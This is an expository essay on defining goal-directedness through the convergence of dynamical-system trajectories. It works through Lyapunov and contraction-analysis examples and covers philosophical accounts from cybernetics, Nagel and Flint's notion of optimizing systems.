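# Goal-directedness as convergence of trajectories, and what contraction analysis can show about it

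## The question and the basic ideas of convergence

Goal-directed behaviour is aimed at an outcome rather than merely having one. Philosophers, biologists and artificial intelligence researchers have all tried to explain the difference. Some of their accounts depend only on how a system moves. On these accounts, a goal-directed system reaches a small range of states from many different starting points, and gets back on course when something disturbs it. The idea goes back to cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in animals and machines that Norbert Wiener founded in the 1940s. Control theorists have since developed exact methods for proving that a system settles, and these may help make the idea exact too.

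A marble pushed up the side of a bowl rolls back and comes to rest at the bottom. A woodpecker hunting for grubs, blown off the trunk by a gust, flies back and goes on pecking. Both return after a push, but in *Goal-directed systems and the good* the philosopher Mark Bedau takes it as obvious that only the woodpecker is directed to a goal, which fits common sense. We could explain the difference by saying that the bird wants food, knows where grubs live and benefits from eating. Anyone who defines goal-directedness only by motion cannot use these explanations, and must either find the difference in the motion or accept the marble as a minimal case of having a goal. Bedau calls the task of excluding marbles and pendulums the equilibrium problem.

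### States, trajectories and attractors

The vocabulary comes from dynamical systems theory, the branch of mathematics that deals with change over time. A *state* is a description of a system complete enough to determine what it does next, given the forces on it. For a marble rolling back and forth along a single line across the bowl, the state consists of its position x and its velocity v. Position alone is not enough, because a marble halfway up the side could be moving up or down, and where it goes next depends on which. All the possible states together make up the *state space*, which here is a plane with axes x and v. A *trajectory* is the path of the state through this space, not the path of the marble across the bowl. A marble released from the side overshoots the bottom, climbs to a lower height on the other side and rolls back, while its trajectory spirals inward to the point where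 x and v are both zero.

That point is an *attractor*, a set of states (in this case a set with one member) that nearby trajectories approach and then stay near. A state of rest is not always an attractor. A marble balanced on top of an upturned bowl is at rest, but the slightest push makes it roll away. The *basin of attraction* of an attractor is the set of all starting states from which trajectories approach it. The basin is a region of state space, not of the bowl, so whether a marble is in it depends on the marble's speed as well as its position. A marble at the very bottom of an upright bowl is outside the basin if it is moving fast enough to clear the rim.

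A *perturbation* is an outside change to the state of a running system, or to the forces acting on it. A finger that shoves the marble changes its state, and a strip of card wedged across the bowl changes the forces. The proposal seems to require both arrival from many starting points and recovery from disturbances, but for shoves these are the same requirement. A shove that leaves the marble inside the basin gives it a new starting state, from which it reaches the bottom by the definition of a basin. The card changes the law by which the marble moves, so the old basin no longer applies, and the marble may well come to rest against the card. A woodpecker that meets wire netting on one side of a trunk, by contrast, can try the other side.

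These terms are harder to apply to the woodpecker. Its state would have to include the bird, the tree and the grubs, and nobody could write that down. The *target set*, the small set of states toward which the system supposedly moves, would most naturally be the states in which the bird has a grub in its beak. This set is not an attractor, because the bird swallows the grub, grows hungry and hunts again. If the woodpecker has an attractor at all, it is more like the whole cycle of hunting and feeding, which ends when the bird dies.

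Attractors with many members are common. The steady swing of a pendulum clock is one. A more elaborate example comes from Lenia, a computer model in which a grid of cells, each with a value between 0 and 1, is updated repeatedly by one local rule. Some rules and starting grids produce compact patterns, or "creatures", that keep their form as they move across the grid. Cool, Hartl and colleagues (2026), in *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent*, treat each creature as an attractor in the space of all possible grids. The attractor is a family of grids, since the same creature can be anywhere and face any direction. To set its boundary, they took 5,400 snapshots of each creature in its normal form, computed a typical profile of cell values, and used the largest departure from that profile as the limit. Then they made the update rule blind to a three-by-three patch of cells, placing the patch at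 each active cell of the creature in turn. In many runs the creature regained its form, sometimes moving in a new direction. In others it died out, spread without limit or turned into something else, and Cool and colleagues interpret these outcomes as exits from the basin. They could not map the whole basin, because the space of grids is far too large to enumerate and any one kind of perturbation explores only part of it.

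### Three things called convergence

The word "convergence" can refer to at least three different facts about trajectories. The marble exhibits all of them, so they are hard to tell apart in that example.

Trajectories may approach a target set. For example, a pendulum clock settles into the same regular beat whether it starts with a wide swing or a fairly narrow one.

Trajectories may approach each other without settling at a fixed point. If two identical bowls are bolted to the deck of a ship and a marble is released at a different place in each, neither marble comes to rest while the ship rolls, but the two soon roll in step. Contraction is the strict form of this property. In *On Three Generalizations of Contraction*, Sontag, Margaliot and Tuller (2014) call a system "contractive" if any two trajectories converge to one another at an exponential rate. They add that the trajectories then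 converge to an attractor, provided that one exists.

Finally, regions of state space may lose volume as they move, even while some of the states in them move apart. Suppose a square patch of starting states is one unit on a side, and the motion doubles its length and quarters its width every second. After ten seconds the patch is about a millionth of a unit wide and has less than a thousandth of its original area, but it is 1,024 units long, so states that began at opposite ends are much farther apart than they were at the start.

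A little algebra shows why the marble does all of this at once. Near the bottom of the bowl it moves approximately like a weight on a damped spring:

dx/dt = v

dv/dt = −(k/m)x − (b/m)v

Here m is the mass, k the strength of the pull toward the bottom, and b the friction. Friction drains energy, so every trajectory approaches the point of rest. Subtracting one marble's equations from another's shows that the difference between the two marbles obeys the same equations, so it also goes to zero. On the ship, the rolling adds the same term to both sets of equations, and the subtraction removes it. The area of any patch of starting states shrinks by the factor e^(−bt/m) in time t. With b/m at 0.5 per second, less than one percent of the area remains after ten seconds.

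Without friction, none of this holds. Simpson-Porco and Bullo analyze this system in *Contraction Theory on Riemannian Manifolds* and find that when b is zero, the trajectories are ellipses around the point of rest and every patch keeps its area. The marble then swings forever, so the bottom of the bowl is no longer an attractor.

The subtraction works only because the equations are linear, meaning that the forces are proportional to displacement and speed. Simpson-Porco and Bullo point out that for linear systems, stability with respect to an attractor is identical to stability of trajectories with respect to one another, whereas for nonlinear systems the second property is much stronger. Anything that people would ordinarily credit with a goal is nonlinear. The clock is nonlinear too, and it has the first kind of stability but not the second. Two identical clocks started half a second apart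 both settle into the proper beat, but they stay half a second apart. Similarly, two copies of one Lenia creature, perturbed in different places, can recover the same form and go off in different directions.

Statements of the proposal tend not to distinguish between trajectories reaching a target and trajectories approaching one another. In *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness*, Heylighen (2022) treats a goal as a kind of attractor and writes that a system automatically compensates for perturbations that push it off its goal-directed trajectory, at least while it remains in the same basin. Remaining in the basin guarantees that the system will reach the attractor, but not that it will return to the trajectory it would otherwise have followed or recover the timing or heading it would have had.

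The same slide occurs in Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020), an essay that defines an optimizing system as one that moves from a broad basin to a small target set despite perturbations. Flint counts a growing tree as an optimizing system even though cutting off branches changes its final shape, since the tree only has to reach full size in some shape. A table of moving billiard balls does not count, Flint says, because if someone moves a ball, the balls come to rest in a different arrangement. But the table might also pass by the standard applied to the tree, because friction brings the balls to rest from any start, and the states in which everything is at rest are a tiny part of all possible states. The billiard balls' trajectories plainly do not converge to each other, but the tree's do not either.

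*Optimization*, by Dovetail, a research group that works on the theory of agents, says in one line that optimization "steers the future into a smaller region of the state-space". Taken literally, that description also fits the stretched patch, which loses volume even as its states move apart.

### Why define goals by trajectories?

Despite the trouble with marbles, this definition is appealing because it assumes little. We usually explain the woodpecker's behaviour by saying that the bird wants grubs and believes they are under the bark. This kind of explanation works well for people and tolerably for birds, but it is much less clear what would count as a belief or a desire in a bacterium or a computer program. Formal theories of choice replace desires with a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how good it is, but this does not help by itself. Dovetail's *Defining optimization*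 observes that any sequence of choices maximizes some utility function, and in the same way any outcome can be declared to have been the target. Requiring the system to reach the target from many starting points rules this out, since a single outcome is no evidence of where the system would have gone from elsewhere.

A definition by trajectories also doesn't need a boundary between agent and world. Flint considers the whole system together, and uses the tree to show why, since no part of a tree does the growing while another part undergoes it. *Optimizer*, another of Dovetail's pages, warns against inferring from optimization that some thing must be performing it. It suggests a way to look for an optimizer, and so for its boundary, without assuming that either exists. If two states differ only in a certain region, and one leads to an optimizing trajectory while the other does not, that is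 good evidence that the optimization is due to the region.

Talk of goals has long seemed to imply that a future outcome causes the behaviour that leads to it. Heylighen holds that attractors remove this mystery, because ordinary causes carry the system toward its goal without conscious intention or backward causation. Bedau thinks this approach fails, but he grants that if it were sound, it would make goal-directedness a normal feature of the natural world that could be described in purely quantitative terms.

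AI safety researchers have a more practical interest. *Defining optimization* reports that there is no accepted formal definition of an optimizing system, and argues that this matters because powerful AI is dangerous through its ability to strongly optimize its environment. It also warns that a definition might settle in principle whether a system optimizes without giving a workable way to check. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes intervention tests meant to distinguish systems that only appear to have goals from those with mechanisms that store and stabilize information about a goal.

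Writers disagree about whether convergence is enough for goal-directedness. Flint and *Defining optimization* accept that it is, and so count the marble as an optimizer, though a weak and boring one. Others add a further condition. Heylighen requires the attractor to lie far from equilibrium, where only a continuing flow of energy can sustain it. Bedau requires the behaviour to be of value to something, and *A Matter of Time* (2026) requires it to preserve the organization of the system itself. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) denies that goals are a property of trajectories at all, and maintains that goal-directedness indicates only how well a formal model fits the system it models.

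Some researchers have not settled on any of these. Cool and colleagues object that Heylighen's condition excludes Lenia however its creatures behave, because Lenia has no obvious counterpart of energy. They would like a scale of goal-directedness that covers the marble, Lenia's creatures and living things, and they leave open whether the geometry of basins alone can provide one.

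## How Lyapunov functions and contraction metrics work

Control theorists can show that a system settles without solving its equations, by finding a quantity that has to shrink as the system moves, whatever trajectory it follows. Solving the equations directly works for a damped spring but for few other systems. *Underactuated Robotics* (Tedrake, 2024) notes that even for a simple pendulum with friction there is in practice no formula for the angle as a function of time. In the method that the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov published in 1892, the shrinking quantity measures how far the state is from a target, while in contraction analysis it measures how far two trajectories are from each other. Such a quantity, called a *certificate* of convergence, may be hard to find, but anyone can then check it against the law of motion without running the system.

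### Lyapunov's direct method

Suppose that the state x changes according to dx/dt = f(x). A *Lyapunov function* V assigns a number to every state. It is zero on the target and positive elsewhere, and it falls along every trajectory until the trajectory reaches the target. The last condition seems to call for knowledge of the trajectories, but the chain rule makes that unnecessary:

dV/dt = (∂V/∂x) f(x)

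The right-hand side depends only on the current state. If it is never positive, a trajectory that starts close enough to the target stays close. If it is negative everywhere off the target, nearby trajectories also converge to the target. If it is at most −αV for some fixed α > 0, then V falls at least as fast as e^(−αt). To conclude something about all starting states, we also need V to grow without limit as the state goes to infinity. Otherwise a trajectory could go to infinity while V kept falling.

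One of Tedrake's examples is the one-variable system dx/dt = −x + x³, with zero as the target. Let V = x²/2. Then dV/dt = x(−x + x³) = −x² + x⁴, which is negative whenever x is between −1 and 1, except at zero. A trajectory that starts in this interval can't leave it, since V would have to rise, so the whole interval belongs to the basin of attraction. This estimate of the basin is exact, because a trajectory that starts at 1 or −1 stays there, and one that starts beyond them goes to infinity.

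For a pendulum with friction, energy is the natural choice of V. Let θ be the angle from the hanging position, ω the angular velocity, m the mass, l the length, g the acceleration due to gravity and b the friction:

ml² dω/dt = −mgl sin θ − bω

V = ½ml²ω² + mgl(1 − cos θ)

Differentiating V and substituting the law of motion gives dV/dt = −bω². This is never positive, but it is zero at the top of every swing, where the pendulum stops for an instant, so the strict condition fails.

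Joseph LaSalle found a way to handle such cases. If V never rises and the trajectory stays within a bounded region, the state converges to the largest set in which it could remain forever with dV/dt equal to zero. A pendulum at the top of a swing cannot remain there, because gravity sets it moving again. It can remain only at rest, hanging straight down or balanced straight up. The balanced state has V = 2mgl, so a pendulum that starts with less energy than that must end up hanging. For a one-metre pendulum that starts at the bottom, this means a speed below about 6.3 metres per second. This limit is cautious, because a faster pendulum, which may go over the top several times, also ends up hanging except in the rare case where it comes to rest exactly at the balance point.

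A better choice of V makes LaSalle's argument unnecessary. Schuster (2024), in *Nonlinear Systems and Control*, adds a quadratic term to the energy. If we divide the energy by ml² and write a for g/l and c for b/(ml²), one version that works is

V = a(1 − cos θ) + ½ω² + ½cθω + ¼c²θ²

for which dV/dt = −½c(ω² + aθ sin θ). As long as θ is between −π and π, this is negative everywhere except at rest. Schuster concludes that Lyapunov's conditions are only sufficient. If one V fails, another may succeed, so a failed attempt is no evidence that a system lacks an attractor.

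These proofs assume a fixed law of motion, but a card wedged across a bowl changes the law. Tedrake handles uncertain laws by looking for a single V that decreases under all of them. Suppose the cubic term in the one-variable example has an unknown coefficient between 3/4 and 3/2. Then V = x²/2 decreases in every case as long as x is within about 0.82 of zero. Suppose instead that an unknown constant push, between −1/4 and 1/4, acts on the original system. The push moves the resting point, so V can no longer fall all the way to zero, but it still decreases whenever x is 0.82 away from zero on either side. A state that starts closer than that will therefore stay closer, but it is no longer guaranteed to reach the target.

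A Lyapunov proof for a machine with a controller, built for a purpose, has the same form as the proof for a weight on a rod. Tedrake considers a pole hinged to a cart, where the controller pushes the cart to bring the pole's energy to the level it would have standing upright at rest. V is half the squared difference between the actual and the desired energy. By LaSalle's argument, the pole ends up with the desired energy unless it starts hanging exactly at rest, in which case the controller never moves it. The target is a whole curve of states along which the pole swings up toward the vertical, and a second controller has to take over to keep it upright.

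Optimal control, the theory of how to act at the least total cost, connects Lyapunov functions more closely to goals. Suppose that every moment spent away from the target has a cost, and that a controller always minimizes the total cost still to come. Tedrake points out that this remaining cost can serve as V, since it falls at exactly the rate at which the controller incurs cost. So a system that pursues a goal perfectly has a Lyapunov function with a natural meaning. But having a Lyapunov function doesn't show that a system pursues a goal. Any V that falls to zero equals the sum of its own future decreases, so we can describe any such V as a remaining cost, including the energy of a damped pendulum.

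### From neighbouring trajectories to a contraction metric

Contraction analysis does not require specifying a target first. Its main reference in control theory is *On Contraction Analysis for Nonlinear Systems* (1998) by Winfried Lohmiller and Jean-Jacques Slotine, although the idea is older. Aminzare and Sontag (2014) report that Demidovich and Yoshizawa, among others, had found it independently. Davydov and Bullo (2024), in *Perspectives on Contractivity in Control, Optimization, and Learning*, trace it to Stefan Banach's work of 1922 and list eight names in the literature for the contraction condition or closely related conditions.

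Let the law of motion be dx/dt = f(x, t), so that it may change with time, and consider two trajectories that are a tiny displacement δx apart at the same moment. One moves with velocity f(x, t) and the other with velocity f(x + δx, t). For a small enough displacement, the difference between these velocities is Jδx. Here J is the *Jacobian*, the matrix whose entry in row i and column j gives the change in the velocity of the i-th variable per unit change in the j-th variable. Therefore

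d(δx)/dt = J δx

For two marbles near the bottom of a bowl, J is the same everywhere, and subtracting one marble's equations from the other's gives the same equation for δx. In a nonlinear system, J varies from state to state, but the equation is still linear in δx.

The squared length of the displacement is δxᵀδx, where ᵀ turns a column into a row. By the product rule, its rate of change is δxᵀ(J + Jᵀ)δx. The symmetric part of J is (J + Jᵀ)/2. If its eigenvalues are at most −λ at every state and time, for some positive λ, then all small displacements shrink at least as fast as e^(−λt).

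Many systems fail this test even though their trajectories do converge, because the test uses ordinary length. Lohmiller and Slotine replaced ordinary squared length with δxᵀMδx, where M is a symmetric matrix that can vary with the state and the time. They required M to be uniformly positive definite, which means that δxᵀMδx is never less than some fixed positive multiple of the ordinary squared length. Without this condition the new "distance" could go to zero just because M did. The product rule now gives

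d(δxᵀMδx)/dt = δxᵀ(dM/dt + MJ + JᵀM)δx

where dM/dt is the rate at which M changes along the trajectory. Suppose that, at every state and time,

dM/dt + MJ + JᵀM ≤ −2λM

in the sense that putting δxᵀ in front of both sides and δx behind them gives a true inequality for every δx. Then the squared length falls at least as fast as e^(−2λt), and the length at least as fast as e^(−λt). An M with this property is a *contraction metric*, and λ is the *contraction rate*.

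So far the argument covers only trajectories that are very close together. To extend it, join any two starting states by a curve and let every point of the curve move according to the law. After time t, each tiny piece of the curve is at most e^(−λt) times its original length, so the whole curve is too. The distance between the two trajectories is the length of the shortest curve between them, which cannot be longer than this one.

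This step relies on the condition holding at every state the moving curve passes through, not just along the two trajectories. In the system dx/dt = −x + x³, the Jacobian is −1 + 3x², which is negative only when x is within about 0.58 of zero, but the basin of attraction extends to 1. Trajectories that start at 0.9 and 0.95 both go to zero, but they draw apart at first because the one from 0.9 initially moves nearly twice as fast. Ordinary distance therefore fails as a contraction metric in part of the basin, though converse theorems guarantee that some other metric works inside it.

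### A worked example

The need for M is easiest to see in a linear system with two variables:

dx/dt = −x + 10y

dy/dt = −y

The Jacobian has rows (−1, 10) and (0, −1), and both of its eigenvalues are −1. Every trajectory therefore goes to zero, and so does the difference between any two. But the symmetric part of the Jacobian has rows (−1, 5) and (5, −1), with eigenvalues 4 and −6, so a displacement that is equal in x and y initially grows at rate 4.

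In the exact solution, two trajectories that start one unit apart in both x and y are (1 + 10t)e^(−t) apart in x and e^(−t) apart in y after time t. The ordinary distance between them starts at 1.4, rises to 4.1 at about t = 0.9, and falls to 0.34 by t = 5. The difference in x grows at first because the difference in y adds to it faster than it decays, and it shrinks once the difference in y is small enough. Someone who watched the system only for the first half unit of time would conclude that its trajectories diverge.

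Now let M be the diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 100, which means measuring y in units one tenth as large. Since M is constant, dM/dt is zero. MJ + JᵀM has rows (−2, 10) and (10, −200), and adding 2λM gives a matrix with rows (−2 + 2λ, 10) and (10, −200 + 200λ). This matrix must have no positive eigenvalue. For λ up to 1, that requires 400(1 − λ)² ≥ 100, so the largest possible λ is 1/2. Measured with this M, the distance between any two trajectories shrinks from the start at a rate of at least 1/2.

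If the second entry of M is s² instead of 100, the rate is 1 − 5/s. This is zero for s = 5 and 0.9 for s = 50, and it approaches 1 as s grows but never reaches it. As the rate improves, though, distance in the metric becomes a worse guide to ordinary distance. The ordinary distance at time t is at most 10e^(−t/2) times its starting value with s = 10, and at most 50e^(−0.9t) times with s = 50. Because the factor in front depends on the metric, a contraction rate means little unless the metric is also given.

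### Disturbances and moving targets

In a contracting system the effect of a single shove dies away like any other difference. A disturbance that goes on acting is another matter. Tsukamoto, Chung and Slotine (2021), in *Contraction Theory for Nonlinear Stability Analysis and Learning-based Control*, compare a trajectory of dx/dt = f(x, t) with a trajectory of the same system under an added disturbance whose size is never more than d. Let κ be the largest eigenvalue that M has at any state or time, divided by the smallest. (It is a bound on what mathematicians call the condition number of M.) Once the effects of different starting states have died away, the distance between the two trajectories is at most

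(d/λ)√κ

In the metric M, a separation D shrinks at a rate of at least λD, while the disturbance increases it at a rate of at most d times the square root of M's largest eigenvalue. D therefore cannot grow beyond the point where these two rates are equal. Dividing by the square root of M's smallest eigenvalue converts this limit back to ordinary distance and produces the factor √κ.

In the worked example, λ is 1/2 and κ is 100, so the bound is 20d. No diagonal metric gives a smaller bound, since changing s from 10 in either direction increases it. A constant disturbance of size d moves the system's resting point by at most about 10.1d, roughly half the bound.

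Flint's definition does not specify how large the perturbations may be or how much error they may leave. The bound gives both figures, but the error it limits is the distance from the course the system would have taken without the perturbations. It is relevant to a goal only if that course leads to one.

Sometimes the target moves. In *Advances in Contraction Theory for Robust Optimization, Control, and Neural Computation*, Bullo, Coogan and colleagues consider a contracting system whose resting point depends on a changing parameter. They prove that in the long run the state lags behind the resting point by at most L/λ² times the speed of the parameter, where λ is the contraction rate and L is the most that a unit change in the parameter can change the system's velocity. The simplest case is a follower with dx/dt = −λ(x − p), where p is the target's position. If λ is 2 per second and the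 target moves at one metre per second, the follower settles half a metre behind. A higher contraction rate shortens the lag but never removes it. Removing it requires information about the target's motion. Adding dp/dt to the follower's velocity makes the error go to zero, and Bullo and colleagues give a general version of this correction.

### Combining contracting parts

The worked example can also be read as a hierarchy of two systems. The variable y decays regardless of x and drives x, which would also decay on its own. Tsukamoto and colleagues show that a hierarchy of any number of contracting systems converges as a whole if each level's influence on the next is bounded. The top level converges regardless of what happens below it, so differences at the top act on the next level as a disturbance that dies away, and the same happens at each level further down. In the example, such a disturbance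 causes the temporary growth from 1.4 to 4.1.

Feedback is less forgiving. Take two systems that contract at rates c₁ and c₂ when the state of the other is held constant. Let g₁₂ be the most that a unit change in the second can alter the velocity of the first, and g₂₁ the reverse. The pair contracts if

c₁c₂ > g₁₂g₂₁

This is the two-system case of a rule that Davydov and Bullo state for any number of systems. They build a matrix with the negatives of the rates on the diagonal and the couplings in the other entries. If all the eigenvalues of this matrix have negative real parts, the whole network contracts. With both rates equal to 1 and both couplings equal to 1/2, the pair contracts at rate 1/2.

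When the couplings are too strong, the whole system may not converge even if each part would on its own. In the system dx/dt = −x + 2y, dy/dt = −y + 2x, each variable would settle if the other stayed constant, but together they grow without bound, because x + y grows as e^t. If we change the second equation to dy/dt = −y − 2x, the difference between any two trajectories shrinks at rate 1, however strong the two opposite couplings are, as long as they are equally strong. Davydov and Bullo's rule uses the strengths of the couplings but not their signs, so it does not show that the second system converges. The second system is an example of negative feedback, the mechanism by which the cyberneticists hoped to explain purpose.

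If two laws contract in the same constant metric, a system that obeys their sum contracts at the sum of their rates. None of these combination rules requires one part to direct the others, so they suggest how something like Flint's growing tree might converge as a whole.

### What each method can prove

Tsukamoto and colleagues set the two methods side by side. The main points of their comparison are as follows.

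| | Lyapunov's method | Contraction analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity that falls | Any suitable function V of the state | δxᵀMδx, always quadratic in the displacement |
| Conclusion | Trajectories approach a point or set, exponentially or more slowly | Trajectories approach each other exponentially |
| Laws that change with time | Extra conditions | The same condition as for fixed laws |
| Effect of disturbances | Easy to bound if convergence is exponential, harder otherwise | Easy to bound |
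| Systems in a hierarchy | The usual energy arguments are awkward | The parts combine directly |

Slotine co-wrote both this comparison and the 1998 paper, and the comparison favours contraction. But Tsukamoto and colleagues want to help readers judge which notion of stability suits a problem, not to replace Lyapunov's method. One advantage they stress is that a contraction metric is easier for a computer to search for, because it is a matrix, whereas V can be any function.

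Much of the simplicity comes from requiring exponential convergence, which excludes some systems that do converge. All trajectories of dx/dt = −x³ go to zero, and the Lyapunov function V = x²/2 is enough to prove it. But they slow down so much near zero that no exponential bound holds, so no contraction metric exists.

In another of Tsukamoto and colleagues' examples, the velocity of x₁ is −x₁ + x₁x₂ and that of x₂ is −x₁² − x₂. When we differentiate V = (x₁² + x₂²)/2, the x₁²x₂ terms cancel, leaving dV/dt = −2V, so every trajectory converges to zero exponentially. But neighbouring trajectories can move apart at first. If two of them start near x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 3 with a small difference in x₁, that difference grows to about two and a half times its original size before it shrinks. We can therefore use ordinary distance to show that trajectories converge to the target, but not as a contraction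 metric.

The opposite case is dx/dt = −x + e^t. Any two solutions approach each other at rate 1, but all of them go to infinity, so a system can contract without settling at a point. If the law of motion does not change with time and the system contracts throughout its state space, however, all trajectories converge to a single resting point.

Lyapunov's method is the more direct counterpart of the proposal about goals, because V has to be defined relative to a target and M does not. Contraction gives a stronger result where it applies. The system's starting state eventually stops affecting its behavior, and the contraction rate and metric together determine how well the system withstands a given disturbance.

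### Limit cycles and target surfaces

Many systems that converge in some useful sense always keep some trace of their starting states. Davydov and Bullo observe that a system with a conserved quantity cannot contract, and neither can one whose law stays the same when everything in it shifts by the same amount. Lenia is an example of the latter. If two separate grids hold the same creature, but one creature starts ten cells further left, their positions will always differ by ten cells. In some systems of this kind, the distance between trajectories may not shrink, but it never grows, a property called weak contraction. Other extensions of the theory apply the test only to certain differences between states.

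*Partial contraction* uses an auxiliary system. Suppose that two identical clocks have states x₁ and x₂, that each would follow dx/dt = h(x) alone, and that a link of strength k pulls them together:

dx₁/dt = h(x₁) + k(x₂ − x₁)

dx₂/dt = h(x₂) + k(x₁ − x₂)

Now consider a third, imaginary system with state q:

dq/dt = h(q) − 2kq + k(x₁ + x₂)

Replacing q with x₁ gives the first clock's equation, and replacing it with x₂ gives the second's, so both clocks are solutions of the imaginary system. If k is large enough for that system to contract in q, its solutions approach each other, and the clocks end up ticking together. The target is the surface of joint states where x₁ equals x₂. The pair does not contract in the full sense, because when the clocks tick still depends on how they started. Tsukamoto and colleagues state the general principle that if the imaginary system contracts and one of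 its solutions has some property, such as lying on a target surface, then every trajectory of the real system acquires that property exponentially fast.

*Transverse contraction* suits a single clock. It requires displacements to shrink only in directions that cut across the flow. Displacements along the flow, which correspond to being early or late, need not shrink. For example, a point might move around a centre with its radius r obeying dr/dt = 1 − r and its angle increasing at a constant rate. Any two such points approach the circle of radius 1, and the difference between their radii shrinks as e^(−t), but the angle between them stays constant. A closed path that attracts nearby trajectories in this way is a *limit cycle*.

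*k-contraction* replaces length with k-dimensional volume. For k = 1 it is ordinary contraction, for k = 2 areas shrink, and when k is the number of variables, the volume of any region of state space shrinks. Under ordinary distance, a system is k-contracting if the k largest eigenvalues of the symmetric part of J add up to less than some fixed negative number at every state. In the worked example the eigenvalues were 4 and −6, which add up to −2, so areas shrink from the start even while some lengths grow.

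If a system shrinks every area in its state space, and its law doesn't change over time, it can't have a limit cycle. If it had one, a surface stretched across the loop would shrink toward zero area as it moved with the system. But the surface's edge would stay on the loop, and a surface spanning a fixed loop can't have an area arbitrarily close to zero. Every bounded trajectory in such a system ends at a state of rest, though different trajectories may end at different ones. For example, a marble on a track with two hollows has two variables, position and velocity, and friction shrinks areas in its state space at the same rate everywhere. The marble must therefore come to rest, either in one of the hollows or, very rarely, balanced on the ridge between them.

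## Convergence as the definition of an optimizer

### Purpose as feedback

The view that convergence is enough for having a goal grew out of work on weapons. During the Second World War, Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that would forecast where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces to this project an essay that he regards as central to the founding of the field, *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), by Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow. They classify behaviour by what an observer can see from outside, ignoring a thing's materials and inner workings. Behaviour is purposeful, in their sense, if we can interpret it as directed to a final condition in which the thing stands in a definite relation, in space or time, to some other object or event. A torpedo that homes on a ship behaves purposefully.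 A clock does not, they argue, because its movement is orderly but leads to no particular final condition. (A clock does have an attractor, its regular beat, so later versions of the view would let it in.)

The torpedo works by negative feedback. Its error, the difference between where it is heading and where the ship is, controls its steering so that the error shrinks. Rosenblueth and colleagues think that a snake striking at a frog also has a purpose but uses no feedback during the strike, which is probably over before the snake's eyes and nerves could correct it.

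A system that uses feedback can still miss its goal. Suppose a torpedo measures its heading error once a second and turns back by k times that amount, so that each correction multiplies the error by 1 − k. With k = 0.5, an error of 10 degrees falls to 5 and then to 2.5. With k = 1.5, it goes to −5 and then 2.5, so the torpedo overshoots but still settles. With k = 2.5, it goes to −15, then 22.5, then −33.75, and the torpedo misses. Rosenblueth and colleagues compare this kind of failure to a patient with a damaged cerebellum lifting a glass of water. The patient's hand swings more and more widely as the glass nears the mouth, and the water spills.

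The 1943 essay counted behaviour as purposeful only if it was active, meaning that the object itself supplied the energy. A thrown object is passive, and presumably so is a rolling marble, so the marble was no problem for the essay. But the restriction did not last, and Tugby points out in *Teleology* that by 1950 Rosenblueth and Wiener were giving a magnetic compass and a weighted roulette wheel as examples of goal-directed things.

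### Persistence and plasticity

Over the next two decades Gerd Sommerhoff, R. B. Braithwaite and Ernest Nagel tried to state what homing weapons have in common with organisms, without tying the answer to a particular mechanism. They relied on two properties, *plasticity* and *persistence*. Plasticity is reaching the same outcome from different starting points or by different routes, and persistence is returning to a course toward the outcome after being deflected. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, illustrates both with a falcon, which finds its prey from anywhere in a field and adjusts its flight if the prey moves or something gets in the way.

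Nagel made the idea more exact. Let S be a system in a goal state G that depends on several parts of S. Suppose one part changes enough to take S out of G if the others stayed the same. S is directed toward G if the other parts then change so that S remains in G or returns to it. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) uses Nagel's example of the water content of human blood, which the body holds at 90 percent. When someone drinks a lot of water, the kidneys excrete more, and without this response the blood would stay diluted. The more kinds and sizes of change a system can compensate for, the more strongly directed it is. Nagel and Braithwaite therefore treated goal-directedness as a matter of degree, although Nagel also required the parts to be independent of one another, in order to exclude the marble.

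Nagel relied on behaviour, even though intentions seem much closer to what we mean by a goal, because some goal-directed processes involve no intentions. A tadpole developing into a frog is a clear case, and nothing in a tadpole resembles a desire to be a frog. The biologist Ernst Mayr proposed instead that a process is goal-directed if an evolved program, such as a genetic one, guides it. Nagel objected that the knee reflex is programmed but has no goal, and that we can't observe these programs, so we must be judging by something else. Okasha finds the second objection weak, because how we recognize a thing may differ from what makes it that thing. We usually recognize gold by its colour and weight, but it is gold because of the number of protons in its atoms. Persistence and plasticity could likewise be good evidence of a goal without being what makes a process goal-directed.

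### Flint's optimizing systems

Flint came to a similar idea from computer science, by asking what a program that solves an optimization problem has in common with a team of people building a house. In *The ground of optimization*, he answers that both move from a broad basin of configurations into a small target set, even if something perturbs them on the way. A configuration is an arrangement of all the matter in the system, including the builders or the computer, so a program that finds a square root by successive corrections counts as an optimizer only together with the computer that runs it.

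Similarly, the house-building system includes the builders. Flint imagines them in a sealed chamber with food, beds, light, materials, a blueprint and a reason to build. If someone comes in at night and removes some walls, the crew replaces them the next day. If someone scrambles all the atoms in the chamber, the crew is gone and the system no longer tends toward a house. Even without interference, the chamber eventually runs out of power and everything in it decays. To allow for this, Flint suggests either assuming an outside source of power or requiring convergence only up to some time T.

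He compares optimizing systems by three measures. *Robustness* is how many ways, and how far, we can perturb a system without changing where it ends up. A self-driving car can still cross a city if someone moves it to a different position on the road, but not if someone overwrites critical parts of its computer's memory. *Duality* is how well we can separate the part that optimizes from the part being optimized, which is easy for a robot moving a vase. *Retargetability* is whether a microscopic change can give the system a different target. Changing a few memory cells can make the robot take the vase somewhere else, but changing the shape of a tree's leaves would require editing the genes in all its cells at once.

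Flint's clearest example of these measures is a ball in a small valley. Like the marble in its bowl, the ball recovers from a shove but not from a barrier on the slope, and if we turn it into a cube it won't roll at all. If we add a robot with the goal of getting the ball to the bottom, the target stays the same, but the robot can lift the ball over the barrier, and a well-designed one can overcome many other obstacles that would stop the ball alone. Flint concludes that the ball alone and the ball with the robot differ in degree, with a series of systems in between.

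The degrees do not quite form a single scale, though. Flint notes that the robot makes the system more fragile in some respects. A flipped sign in its code can make it carry the ball to the highest point instead of the lowest, while a ball on its own would reach the bottom despite almost any change that small. With the robot, the system withstands more large disturbances but fewer tiny ones. Calling it more robust overall means deciding that barriers matter more than faults in memory.

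The flipped sign is also an example of retargeting, and Flint thinks such changes may point to something like the concept of an agent. He counts the robot's memory as part of the system, so flipping the sign is an ordinary change of state that moves the system from one basin into another. A slight push can also move a marble into a different basin, but only when the marble is balanced on the ridge between two hollows, whereas the robot can be redirected wherever the ball is.

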